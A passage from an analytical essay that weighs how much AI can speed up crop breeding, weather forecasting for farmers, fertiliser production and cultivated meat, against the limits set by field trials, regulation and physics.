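| Select plants until they breed true | 4–5 | 2–4 | 1–2 | Yes, by discarding poor plants early |
| Company field trials | 2–3 | 1–2 | 1–3 | Partly |
| Safety approval | None | None | None to about 9 | Only the paperwork |
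| Official variety trials | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Multiply the seed | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | No |
| Total | 10–13 | 7–11 | 6–11, plus approval | |

Companies can overlap some stages, for example by multiplying seed during the official trials. But the trials and seed multiplication take three or four years whichever method the breeder uses. Even if AI made every earlier stage instant, a single variety would still need about a third of the usual time.

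AI can also help with measurement. Koo writes in *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI* that breeders spend much of the decade measuring plants, mostly by walking through fields with a notebook or tablet and judging them one at a time. Koo works with CGIAR, a worldwide network of public crop research centres, which began testing plant-scanning robots around 2022. Some of the technologies it tried were too expensive or didn't suit local conditions. CGIAR expects its breeders to soon have AI that measures plant traits from phone and drone pictures. The same staff could then measure thousands more plots, but the wheat would still take as long to ripen.

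### The breeder's equation

How fast a crop improves depends on four numbers, which breeders combine in the breeder's equation:

yearly gain = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic spread / years per cycle

Selection intensity is how far the chosen plants average above the population average, in standard deviations. If the breeder keeps the best 10 percent of plants and their merit follows a bell curve, the intensity is 1.755. Accuracy is the correlation between her estimate of each plant's genetic merit and its true merit, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect knowledge. Genetic spread is the standard deviation of true merit among the candidates, here 0.5 tonnes per hectare. A cycle runs from one set of parents to the next.

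Suppose field trials give an accuracy of 0.7 and each cycle takes five years. The gain is 1.755 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 5, or about 0.12 tonnes per hectare a year. With genomic selection the breeder can choose new parents from their DNA without waiting for trials. Her predictions are worse, but she makes them much more often:

| Programme | Accuracy | Years per cycle | Yearly gain (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
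| Field trials | 0.7 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Field trials, perfect accuracy | 1.0 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Genomic selection | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.29 |

Selecting plants every 18 months using mediocre predictions more than doubles the old programme's progress, whereas perfect knowledge of every plant's merit would raise it by less than half if the cycle stayed the same length. On the 18-month cycle, any prediction accuracy above 0.21 gives faster progress than the old programme.

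AI that improves predictions will help most where breeders have already switched to short cycles, and will do little for those who still wait for trials before choosing parents. On the 18-month cycle, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds another 0.12 tonnes a year, as much as the entire old programme delivered.

In theory, three breeding cycles a year at a prediction accuracy of 0.5 would raise yields by 1.3 tonnes per hectare each year, slightly more than ten times the original figure. But winter wheat needs weeks of cold before it will flower, which makes three generations a year very hard even in a growth chamber. Predictions also get worse with each cycle as the plants diverge from those the model was trained on, and collecting new yield data takes a field season. Selection also makes the remaining plants more genetically alike, which leaves less variation to select from.

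Real programmes also progress more slowly than the example. IPK equates a yield gain of almost 0.4 tonnes per hectare with up to 12 years of conventional wheat breeding in Germany, which could mean as little as 0.033 tonnes per hectare a year. One likely reason is that breeders can't select for yield alone. They also need wheat that resists rust and makes good bread, and each extra requirement leaves fewer plants to choose from.

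The equation also describes how fast the breeder's plants improve, not when farmers get them. Quicker breeding cycles would put better varieties into the official trials each year, but each variety would still spend two years there. Farmers would see the usual rate of improvement at first, then a faster one for as long as the breeder kept up the quicker cycles.

### How a computer predicts yield from DNA

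To set up genomic selection, a breeder grows perhaps a few thousand lines, measures their yields and reads their DNA at thousands of markers, which are places where the letters differ between plants. A statistical model then gives each letter at each marker a weight. If lines with an A at some marker tend to yield slightly more than otherwise similar lines with a G, the A gets a small positive weight. A new seedling's predicted yield is the sum of the weights for the letters it carries.

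Most markers don't affect a trait themselves, but they help predict it because they sit near a gene that does, and plants usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Over several generations, the shuffling of chromosomes separates some markers from their genes, which is part of why predictions become less accurate. Adding markers helps only up to a point, because markers close together carry much the same information. *Genomic language model-based genomic prediction in plant breeding* (Alagarasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy often levels off despite more markers and better statistics.

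They propose genomic language models as a way past that plateau. Such a model trains on long stretches of DNA much as a chatbot trains on text. Typically, developers hide some of the letters and train the model to predict them from the surrounding letters. To do this well, it has to learn patterns, such as which sequences tend to switch a gene on and which letters hardly ever change because plants with a different letter did badly. The trained model can turn any stretch of DNA into a list of numbers that summarises those patterns. The breeder then uses these numbers, alongside the markers or instead of them, to predict yield.

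In principle, this lets breeders apply what is learned from one crop to another. A marker weight estimated in German wheat is no use to a sorghum breeder, but the sequence of a gene switch may be similar in both plants. BOTANIC, a model from the start-up Living Models, was trained on 1,600 genomes from 43 plant species and has up to a billion adjustable numbers, according to AgTechNavigator's *Living Models emerges from stealth with $7m to build AI ‘foundation models’*. It reportedly matched the best existing models on 22 benchmark tasks after training on only eight chips. Matching them with so few chips is impressive, but BOTANIC did not outperform them, and the tasks were all done on a computer.

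Breeders would still need field trials even with a better DNA model. The model can learn which sequences look functional, but it can't learn how they affect yield in a dry May without yield data from dry Mays. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) stores more than 130,000 samples of rice and has been able to use only about 5 percent of its collections in breeding, according to CSIS. Machines could read the DNA of all the samples fairly quickly, but every yield measurement takes a plot of land and a growing season.

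Prediction also lets breeders try out crosses on a computer. With 1,000 possible parents there are 499,500 different pairs, far more than anyone could cross by hand. The software uses the DNA of two parents to simulate how their chromosomes might shuffle, then predicts the yield of thousands of simulated offspring. It can then rank the pairs by the predicted yield of their best few offspring, which matters more to a breeder than the average. In *AI cracks the code for faster, better crops* (Ma and Chen, 2026), Li Huihui, deputy director of the National Nanfan Research Institute at the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, says Chinese breeders used to test thousands of combinations to find one superior hybrid and now use such predictions before field trials begin.

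Virtual crosses let breeders select more strictly, but with diminishing returns. Keeping the best plant in a hundred instead of the best in ten raises the selection intensity from 1.755 to about 2.67, and keeping the best in a million raises it only to about 4.95. Breeders also still have to produce the plant they want, and if it is one seed in a million, they have to grow a great many seeds to find it. The pairs of parents with the highest predictions also tend to be ones the model has overestimated, so their offspring will almost certainly fall somewhat short of those predictions in the field.

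### Field results and company forecasts

The IPK wheat study is one of the better tests of AI prediction so far. The team collected yields for more than 13,200 lines and hybrids grown at 31 sites in Central Europe between 2010 and 2022. They combined these yields with about 10,000 genetic markers and daily temperature and rainfall, then compared statistical models with deep learning. Modelling how genes and environment interact made predictions for new hybrids up to 23 percent more accurate, which would raise an accuracy of 0.5 to about 0.62. The team then used the best model to forecast the lines' performance in 117 environments. In these forecasts, picking the best tenth of lines for each environment, instead of the best tenth on average, gave the extra 0.4 tonnes per hectare.

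Those yields came from real fields, but the extra 0.4 tonnes is a forecast based on old trials. The gain is also largely a one-off, because it comes from growing existing plants in places that suit them. And the model could use recorded weather, whereas a farmer sowing in October has to guess what June will be like. Even half of that gain would still be remarkable, since it needs no new genes.

Most of the bolder numbers come from companies with something to sell:

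| Who | Crop | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPK | Winter wheat | Almost 0.4 tonnes per hectare more | Past field trials and a model's forecast |
| Living Models | Many crops | 1 to 4 years off a cycle of 8 to 12 | The company's reading of academic studies |
| DNA Harvest Partners | Rapeseed | Half the time and half the cost | The company's goal |
| Heritable Agriculture | Strawberry | In supermarkets within four years | The chief executive's prediction |

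The claim by Living Models is believable, since genomic selection can remove one to three field seasons when it works. DNA Harvest Partners, a breeding company in Singapore, simulates millions of rapeseed crosses and is working with the South Korean gene-editing firm ToolGen, according to AgNavigator's *From edit to outcome*. DNA Harvest Partners' promise to halve time and cost is harder to reconcile with the timetable, because official trials and seed multiplication still take as long as before.

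Heritable Agriculture, which began inside Google's research arm X, builds virtual models of plants that combine their genes with soil and weather data. Its chief executive, Brad Zamft, expects a new strawberry "on supermarket shelves in four years from start to finish" for a few million dollars, as quoted in Agroempresario's *Can AI deliver new crops in just four years?* (2026). He says the company has checked its predictions in real plants of several species. The strawberry is still a forecast, and strawberries are an easy case because growers propagate them from runners. A breeder who finds one excellent seedling can copy it straight away, without years of inbreeding.

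Breeders have developed a new variety in four years without AI, even for a cereal. In 1962 breeders at IRRI in the Philippines crossed a tall Indonesian rice with a dwarf one from Taiwan, and in 1966 they released IR8, one of the most important varieties of the century. They had no DNA data and hardly any computing, but the climate allowed more than one rice generation a year, and they accepted a variety with chalky grain and poor resistance to several diseases. So a strawberry variety developed in four years would be good evidence that AI can make breeding quick and cheap, but not that AI lets breeders do something they couldn't do before.

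AI has made more obvious progress in the laboratory. *Designing the Future Granary* (Yan, 2026) describes several 2025 projects by Gao Caixia's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The group used AI to redesign gene-editing proteins, and one new editor was 14 times as efficient at changing DNA in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. Another project used a fast-copying plant virus instead of AI to evolve a rice immune receptor inside tobacco leaves within weeks. The original receptor recognised three variants of a protein from the rice blast fungus, and the evolved version recognised six. Breeders could never have run that many generations of whole rice plants. Getting from protein recognition in tobacco leaves to protecting rice in the field will still take several years.

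### Why good edits fail in the field

Gene editing works best on traits that depend on one or a few genes. The Chinese company Qi Biodesign raised the share of oleic acid in soybean oil above 80 percent by editing a gene for an enzyme that processes fatty acids, according to Caixin's *Beijing Backs Gene-Edited Crops in Major High-Tech Farming Push* (2026). A laboratory can measure that share in a handful of beans. Shoppers in Japan can buy a tomato edited to contain more GABA, a compound that may lower blood pressure.

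Yield is much harder to improve. It depends on many traits, such as how many shoots a plant grows, how deep its roots go, when it flowers and how it copes with disease, and thousands of genes each contribute a little. Many of these traits trade off against each other. For example, wheat plants with more grains in each ear often have lighter grains, so a gene that increases the number of grains can leave the harvest unchanged.

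Much of this doesn't show up in a greenhouse. A potted plant has regular water, plenty of room and few pests or diseases, so an edit that makes it bigger looks like a success. In a crowded field, a bigger plant may simply take light from its neighbours. Its extra leaves may also use up the water in the soil before the grain fills, which could ruin the crop in a dry year.

An edit's effect also depends on the rest of the plant's genes. Thomas Brutnell, head of DNA Harvest Partners, told AgNavigator that this genetic background "can make or break" an edit in the field. His partners at ToolGen give the example of a gene called ALS, in which similar natural mutations affect herbicide sensitivity differently in different weed species. Brutnell sells software meant to solve this problem, so he has a reason to stress it, but breeders have long known that a gene can behave differently in different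 varieties.

Single genes rarely raise yield, and the best evidence for this comes from industry. *Successes and insights of an industry biotech program to enhance maize agronomic traits* (Simmons et al., 2021) describes how the seed company Corteva tested about 1,671 genes in maize fields between 2000 and 2018 and ended up with at least 22 validated leads, or about 1.3 percent. These were mostly added genes, not CRISPR edits, and today's AI might well choose better candidates. But even if the success rate were ten times higher, about seven in eight candidates would still fail, and the company would still need field trials to find out which.

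Small gains are also hard to detect. Suppose that yields from plots of the same wheat have a standard deviation of 8 percent because of soil and chance, and that an edit raises yield by 2 percent. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a breeder needs about 128 plots each of the edited and original wheat. She can sow them all in one autumn if she has the land and money, but they will all get the same year's weather. To find out how the edit does in other years, she has to wait.

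### The law on gene-edited crops in late 2026

Older genetic modification usually adds genes from another species, and most countries regulate the result strictly. Many gene-edited plants contain no foreign DNA and could in principle have arisen by natural mutation. Governments disagree about whether that should exempt them, and several are in the middle of changing their minds:

| Place | Rules in December 2026 | What comes next |
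|---|---|---|
| EU | Strict rules for genetically modified (GM) crops still apply | A simpler route for many edits from July 2028 |
| England | A lighter route has been open since November 2025 | EU rules from July 2028; English route ends in October 2029 |
| United States | Strictness depends mainly on whether a plant pest was part of the process | The government is considering new rules |
| China | Safety certificates case by case, with a lighter track for edits without foreign DNA | State support for gene editing in the current five-year plan |

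The EU adopted its new law on 17 June 2026, but it applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, which still has to settle the detailed procedures. The law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number and type of changes that could have come from conventional breeding, and developers will only need officials to verify that a plant qualifies. All other edited plants are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. A plant edited to tolerate herbicide or to produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1, however small the edit, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Seed bags must carry a label, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

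England moved earlier. Matt Ridley, a science writer and former member of the House of Lords who helped advise the government, says it received that advice in 2021 and the new rules started on 13 November 2025. He complains about the delay in *The EU reset threatens Britain’s one clear Brexit win on gene editing*. Under a food trade agreement with the EU, England will revoke the rules on 17 October 2029, and any edited crop without EU approval will then have to leave the market, according to HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026).

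So the English route will have been open for less than four years, which is shorter than even the quickest gene-editing timetable for wheat. A company that started work the day the route opened would probably have nothing to sell before the route closed. The harm may be limited, because the EU will treat category 1 plants much as England treats its own, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British farming ministry. But a company choosing a ten-year project in 2026 has to rely on rules that nobody has yet used. Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, reports that the industry welcomes easier trade but worries about losing the faster approvals.

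From the industry's point of view, the United States went backwards in December 2024, when a court threw out a 2020 reform and restored the older rules. These cover an engineered plant if, among other things, its developer used DNA from a plant pest or used a plant pest to deliver the new genes, according to Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026). They generally don't cover an edited plant made without any plant pest. Developers of covered plants have to petition for release. The regulations allow 180 days for an answer, but reviews often take longer. A petition numbered in 2025 for soybeans that make milk proteins didn't reach public comment until November 2026. In May 2026 the Department of Agriculture asked whether it should keep distinguishing engineered from conventional organisms at all, according to National Law Review's *USDA Seeks Input on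 Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026).

China issued ten safety certificates for gene-edited crops in 2023 and 2024: five for soybeans, two each for maize and wheat, and one for rice. Caixin reports that a developer with a certificate must still run regional and production trials, get the variety approved, and obtain licences to produce and sell the seed. A lack of registration standards can block edited wheat and rice varieties even after they have certificates, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *China*. The ministry stopped publishing new certificates in 2025, so outsiders can't easily tell how many there are now.

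Chinese researchers estimate that developing a gene-edited crop could take 14 years if China regulates it like a GM crop, but only five under a lighter review for low-risk edits, according to AgTechNavigator's *China must bridge regulatory gap to unlock new breeding technology market potential* (2026). The lighter review would therefore save nine years, while Living Models expects better predictions to save one to four. If both estimates are roughly right, a government could speed up edited crops more by changing its regulations than AI could by improving predictions. The lighter review would also let through more crops with undesirable side effects, although for small edits without foreign DNA the added risk is probably not much greater than in ordinary breeding.

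### How fast farmers adopt better seed

Farmers have sometimes adopted new seed very quickly. The best-studied case is hybrid maize, which comes from crossing two inbred lines and yields much more than either. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) measured when farmers in each part of the United States began planting hybrids, how fast hybrids spread and the share of maize land at which they levelled off. In Iowa, hybrids went from about a tenth of maize land to about nine-tenths in roughly four years during the 1930s.

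Seed is an unusually easy technology to adopt. A farmer can try a new seed on one field, compare it with the next field at harvest and switch completely the following spring. It needs no new buildings and little retraining, unlike electric motors, which factories took nearly 40 years to use well. Griliches found that differences in profit explained much of the variation in how fast hybrids spread. They spread faster in places like Iowa, where they added more to a farmer's income.

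Farmers in Alabama started planting hybrid maize about a decade after farmers in Iowa, mainly because hybrids bred for Iowa do badly in Alabama. Breeders had to develop new ones for the South, and seed companies went to the richest markets first. Farmers' reluctance mattered less. Griliches called hybrid maize "the invention of a method of inventing" because each region needed its own version. Genomic selection also has to be applied region by region. A better prediction method could reach every breeder in the world within a week, but each breeder would still have to use it on local plants in local fields. Even in Iowa, farmers did not plant hybrids widely until more than twenty years after researchers had worked out the basic method.

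The Green Revolution followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. In the 1960s breeders produced short, sturdy wheat and rice that could carry heavy ears without falling over. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, helped by fertiliser and irrigation. *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000* (Evenson and Gollin, 2003) estimated that modern varieties covered 13 percent of the crop area in Asia in 1970 and 82 percent in 1998. In sub-Saharan Africa the share rose from 1 percent to only 27 percent over the same years.

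Much of that gap arose because early breeding programmes had little to offer African farmers. The first varieties suited irrigated Asian fields, while many African farmers grew other crops in places with less reliable water. Cheaper prediction could help, because a small breeding programme that can't afford thousands of trial plots gains more from each plot it can skip. Living Models says it wants to serve breeders of sorghum, cassava and millet, but these crops have comparatively few field records for the first models to learn from.

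## Food production beyond the seed

The short wheat and rice of the Green Revolution gave their biggest harvests only with plenty of fertiliser and water, so an AI-driven repeat would need more than new seed. Amodei hopes for one in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He credits better fertilisers and pesticides, automation and more efficient land use with much of the twentieth century's rise in yields. More advances of this kind, along with more efficient supply chains, "could give us an AI-driven second Green Revolution", he writes, though he gives no figures. He is less confident in AI's ability to end poverty than in its ability to invent things, because economies involve so many human constraints, including corruption.

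AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), provided that governments close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Those gaps are hard to close, and a country that closed all four would probably grow quickly even without AI.

Besides seed, the food supply depends on machines, storage, transport, inputs such as fertiliser, and farmers' decisions. The best evidence that AI already helps poor farmers is about their decisions.

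### Forecasting the monsoon

An Indian farmer who relies on rain wants to sow just after the monsoon arrives. If she sows on the first wet days and a dry fortnight follows, her seedlings may die and she would have to buy seed again. If she waits too long, she loses part of the growing season. A good forecast is worth money to her because it helps her decide when to sow.

AI has made such forecasts much cheaper. Traditional weather models simulate atmospheric physics on supercomputers, while AI models learn from decades of past weather and some can run on a desktop computer, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to the phones of about 38 million farmers. The programme cost roughly $1 million, or about 2.7 US cents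 per farmer.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting method that starts from what a farmer already knows. In one region at about 18° north, historical dates alone give a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June. But a farmer can also see that it hasn't arrived yet, and accounting for that raises the chance to 42 percent. Judged against this tougher standard, the AI models alone weren't good enough to send out at longer lead times. The team therefore combined two of them, one from Google and one from the European weather centre, with the historical record, and weighted each source according to how far ahead the forecast looked.

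They scored each forecast partly by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the monsoon arrived that week and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the monsoon arrived, a 42 percent forecast would score 0.34 and a 9 percent forecast 0.83. From 2000 to 2024, the blend's score for the coming week was about 15 percent better than the informed farmer's. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted the full four weeks. In 2025 the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for about 20 days, and the blend predicted the stall three weeks ahead.

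India's weather office launched its own AI-assisted forecast in May 2026. It covers areas smaller than a district, up to four weeks ahead, with an error of about four days, according to Outlook Business' *How AI Could Make India's Monsoon Forecasts Faster and More Accurate*. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that June rainfall that year was 40 percent below normal and that sowing was down 16 percent by 10 July. About half of India's cropland depends on rain. A farmer there who knows the rain will be late can choose a hardier crop or look for other work, but she still has a shorter season.

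### What farmers do with a forecast

In 2022 researchers ran a randomised trial of an early monsoon forecast in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. They gave the forecast to 497 households and offered insurance to 248, while 495 got neither, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. The forecast came about 40 days ahead and predicted an average year. That was good news for farmers who had feared a late monsoon and bad news for those who had counted on an early one:

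| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Farm investment, in standard deviations | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | 22% less | 0.08 lower (could easily be chance) | 31% less likely to add a crop |
| About the forecast date | No change | No change | No change |
| Late monsoon | 21% more | 0.31 higher | 36% more likely to grow a cash crop |

An average over all the farmers would have hidden most of this, because the two groups responded in opposite ways. Floods in July made the effect on profits harder to measure. The clearest gain was in food consumption per person, which rose by 7 percent, according to *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025). That is about 93 cents more than the comparison group's $13.22 a month. An index of overall welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, slightly more than half the effect of a large irrigation scheme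 in Rwanda.

Others have since made much larger claims. The World Bank's latest *World Development Report* credits an "AI weather forecasting system" in Telangana with net savings of up to $560 per farmer, according to IANS's *India reaps AI gains but job risks loom* (2026), and EPIC India links that figure to the study of nearly 250 villages. Early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, according to a University of Chicago web page. But the trial's forecast didn't use machine learning. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Research produced it with a 2016 method that looks for signs of a tipping point in temperature and humidity. Burlig and her colleagues' main findings also include no average income gain close to a doubling.

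A randomised trial in the state of Odisha used the AI forecast itself, but it can only measure what a voice call adds to a text message. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* reports that 1,007 farmers got the forecast by call and text, and 1,051 by text only. Because both groups received the forecast, comparing them can't show what the forecast is worth.

The programme can be an excellent use of money even if each farmer gains only a few dollars. The economist Michael Kremer estimates that it brings farmers more than $100 for each dollar spent, according to PxD's *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers*. Kremer co-founded PxD, a nonprofit that helped run the programme, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the programme costs 2.7 cents per farmer, so his estimate requires an average gain of only $2.70. The Innovation Commission reviewed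 six randomised trials of forecasts and found that farmers changed their behaviour in five. In the sixth, farmers were getting up to a hundred messages a month about weather, prices and crops, and may have stopped reading them. In four trials, the estimated gain was between $5 and $141 per farmer. Kremer's estimate is therefore plausible, even if many of the 38 million farmers never opened the message.

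Farming advice by phone has a similar record. In a trial with 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that it raised yields modestly and made farmers much less likely to lose their crop. The benefits were concentrated in places hit by certain kinds of bad weather, so better decisions seem to help farmers mainly by reducing their losses in bad years.

### Sprayers that see and tractors without drivers

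Large farms in rich countries already use AI in the field. A camera-guided sprayer films the ground as it drives, tells weeds from crop in a fraction of a second and opens only the nozzles above the weeds. In 2024, researchers at Iowa State University tested John Deere's version on 415 acres of soybeans. It used 76 percent less herbicide on average, with savings of about 44 to 91 percent depending on the field.

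Those savings apply only to the spray aimed at weeds that have already come up. Farmers usually also treat the whole field with a herbicide that stops weeds from sprouting. Suppose herbicide is a tenth of the cost of growing soybeans, and half of that goes on the spray that the cameras control. A 76 percent saving on that spray then lowers the total cost by 3.8 percent. That matters to a farmer with thin margins, and spraying less keeps chemicals out of rivers, but the size of the harvest hardly changes.

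Driverless tractors are similarly limited because they don't make crops grow faster. By 2023, about 70 percent of large American crop farms already used satellite-guided steering, according to the US Department of Agriculture, so drivers have less and less to do. Removing the driver saves a wage and lets the tractor work through the night, which can help a farmer sow everything in a short dry spell.

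In 2017 engineers at Harper Adams University in England grew and harvested a hectare of barley without anyone setting foot in the field. They got about 4.5 tonnes, somewhat less than a typical British crop. Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms*, used the project's data to model English grain farms and concluded that autonomous machines could bring medium-sized farms close to the low costs of very large ones. Farmers buy huge tractors partly to spread one driver's wage over more land, and without the driver, several small tractors can do the same work. The modelled gain depends on one person being able to supervise several machines, so a law that required a person beside each tractor would remove most of it.

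Machines could make a bigger difference in growing fruit and vegetables, where much of the labour is picking. But picking ripe strawberries without bruising them requires a good robotic hand, which is much harder to build than automatic steering.

### Why nitrogen fertiliser takes so much energy

About half of the world's food production depends on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, according to EnterpriseAM's *Stranded fertilizer and costly diesel could cut global harvests in 2027* (2026). Air is 78 percent nitrogen, but the atoms come in pairs joined by one of the strongest bonds in chemistry, and most plants can't use them in that form. Factories break the bond by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst to make ammonia:

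N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The iron catalyst works quickly enough only at about 400 to 500°C. Ammonia tends to break down again at that temperature, so the factory has to compress the gases to more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure. A better catalyst could work in milder conditions, so the catalyst seems like the obvious thing for AI to improve.

Yet most of the energy used to make ammonia goes into the hydrogen. The reaction that combines hydrogen with nitrogen gives off heat. A tonne of ammonia contains about 178 kilograms of hydrogen, which would release about 21 gigajoules if burned, and the best plants that run on natural gas use about 28 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia. Even if every other step used no energy, the saving would be only about a quarter, because no catalyst can make ammonia with less hydrogen in it. A factory can get the hydrogen from water instead of gas, but that takes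 about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, or 8,900 per tonne of ammonia. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $445, about what a tonne of ammonia often sells for in an ordinary year.

AI might do more for the machines that split water. *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024* (Abed, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used AI to screen about 20,000 materials as catalysts for making hydrogen and for converting carbon dioxide. Platinum came out near the top for hydrogen, even though the model had no experimental results on platinum. This is good evidence that the method works, but chemists have known for decades that platinum is an excellent catalyst for making hydrogen and is far too expensive. No AI-designed catalyst has yet noticeably lowered the price of fertiliser.

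Another approach is to have microbes make the nitrogen compounds in the field. The American company Pivot Bio edits the genes of bacteria that live on maize roots so that they keep capturing nitrogen from the air even in fertilised soil. Its product owes more to gene editing than to AI design. *Performance of Selected Commercially Available Asymbiotic N-fixing Products in the North Central Region* (Franzen and colleagues, 2023) compared fertiliser used with products of this type, including Pivot's, against the same rates of fertiliser alone at 61 American sites. Yields rose at two of them, and by the usual statistical standard, chance alone would produce one or two such results.

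Farmers could also save energy by wasting less fertiliser. Worldwide, crops take up a little under half of the nitrogen that farmers apply, and much of the rest washes away or escapes into the air. Raising the share from 45 to 60 percent would allow the same harvest with a quarter less fertiliser, which would save as much energy as the perfect catalyst. Farmers could achieve part of this gain with soil tests, rain forecasts and smaller doses at better times, and AI could help here too by improving their decisions.

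The conflict in the Gulf has since disrupted both gas supplies and shipping. Almost a third of the world's traded urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Urea prices rose to their highest level since 2022, according to the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*. EnterpriseAM reports that four of Bangladesh's five urea plants have shut since March for lack of gas, and that the price of a 50-kilogram sack of fertiliser in Egypt rose from around 270 Egyptian pounds to more than 1,500. By September nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, but a sulphur shortage was keeping phosphate fertiliser expensive, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026).

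Cheaper fertiliser in September doesn't help a crop that needed it in May. MercoPress' *Strait of Hormuz closure, FAO warns of fertilizer scarcity* (2026) quotes Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), on a "crop calendar that cannot be postponed". AI could help a buyer find another supplier sooner, but fertiliser plants would still need gas to run.

### Food from tanks

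In precision fermentation, microbes carrying an added gene turn sugar into a particular protein, such as one found in milk. Cheesemakers have used an enzyme made this way since 1990. Cultivated meat consists of animal cells grown in a nutrient liquid called the medium. Both processes take place in steel tanks, so they don't depend on the seasons. Experiments take days or weeks, which lets researchers test an AI's suggestions far faster than a wheat breeder can. If any parts of food production can make decades of progress in a few years, they are probably these two fields.

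The early progress was indeed very fast. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, calculated that a standard laboratory medium cost about $377 a litre, almost all of it for growth factors, the proteins that tell cells to divide. Pasitka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken*, used one that cost 63 cents. For the factory, the Dutch consultancy CE Delft assumed in 2021 that $450 million would buy a capacity of 10,000 tonnes a year. If each litre of medium yields 100 grams of cells, the main costs come out roughly as follows:

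| Cost | Basis | Dollars per kilogram of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Standard laboratory medium | $377 a litre | 3,770 |
| Cheap medium | $0.63 a litre | 6.30 |
| Factory | 10% of the building cost each year | 4.50 |

With the cheap medium, the total is $10.80 a kilogram before labour, power and cleaning, compared with about $2 to $3 for wholesale chicken. Pasitka and colleagues projected about $13.70 for cultured meat. In *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, the chemical engineer David Humbird (2021) was more pessimistic about equipment and nutrients, and put his cheapest process at $37.

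In *Computer-assisted engineering of hyperstable fibroblast growth factor 2*, Dvorak and colleagues (2018) used a computer to choose nine changes to one growth factor protein, which then stayed active at body temperature for more than 20 days instead of about 10 hours. AI can design such proteins even better now. But once the medium costs 63 cents a litre, making the growth factors even cheaper saves at most a few dollars per kilogram.

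The tanks are harder to improve. Animal cells have no tough outer wall, so stirring them hard enough to supply oxygen can kill them, and the largest tanks used for them hold about 20,000 to 25,000 litres. The cells also divide only about once a day. A bacterium that doubles every half hour could in principle leave 280 trillion descendants in that time, or about 11 million in every millilitre of a 25,000-litre tank. One leaking valve that lets bacteria in can ruin a batch, so these factories need equipment closer to a drug company's than a brewery's.

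Growing protein in tanks still takes some farmland, because the sugar comes from maize or cane. If a microbe turns 15 percent of its sugar into the desired protein, each tonne of protein takes 6.7 tonnes of sugar. Some bacteria can live on hydrogen instead. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently than conventional crops* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) estimates that feeding such microbes with solar power could yield more than ten times as much protein per hectare as any staple crop. Like fertiliser made from water, this food would be cheap only if its electricity were cheap.

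The cultivated meat industry has shrunk while its science has improved. Investment fell from about $1.4 billion in 2021 to $139 million in 2024, according to the Good Food Institute. Believer Meats, whose founder was one of Pasitka's co-authors, built a plant in North Carolina with capacity for about 12,000 tonnes a year. The company received US clearance to sell its meat in October 2025 but closed that December.

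By the end of 2025, Singapore, the United States, Israel, Australia and New Zealand had each approved at least one cultivated meat product. The European Union had approved none, and seven American states had passed bans, some of them temporary. Britain's food regulator aims to finish assessing two products by February 2027. Faster approvals would help companies survive, but they wouldn't lower the cost of the meat to that of chicken.

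### The yield gap

Many farmers could harvest far more with methods that already exist. Agronomists measure this with the yield gap:

yield gap = potential yield − actual yield

The potential yield of a field without irrigation is what a suitable variety would produce with the local sun and rain, enough nutrients, and no weeds, pests or disease. Farmers rarely find it worthwhile to raise yields above about 80 percent of that.

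The gap is especially wide in sub-Saharan Africa. *Can sub-Saharan Africa feed itself?* (Van Ittersum et al., 2016) found that maize farmers in the countries studied harvested about 1.2 to 2.2 tonnes per hectare, or 15 to 27 percent of the potential. A farmer who harvests 1.7 tonnes per hectare where 8 are possible could reach the practical target of 6.4 tonnes, nearly four times her present harvest, without any new invention.

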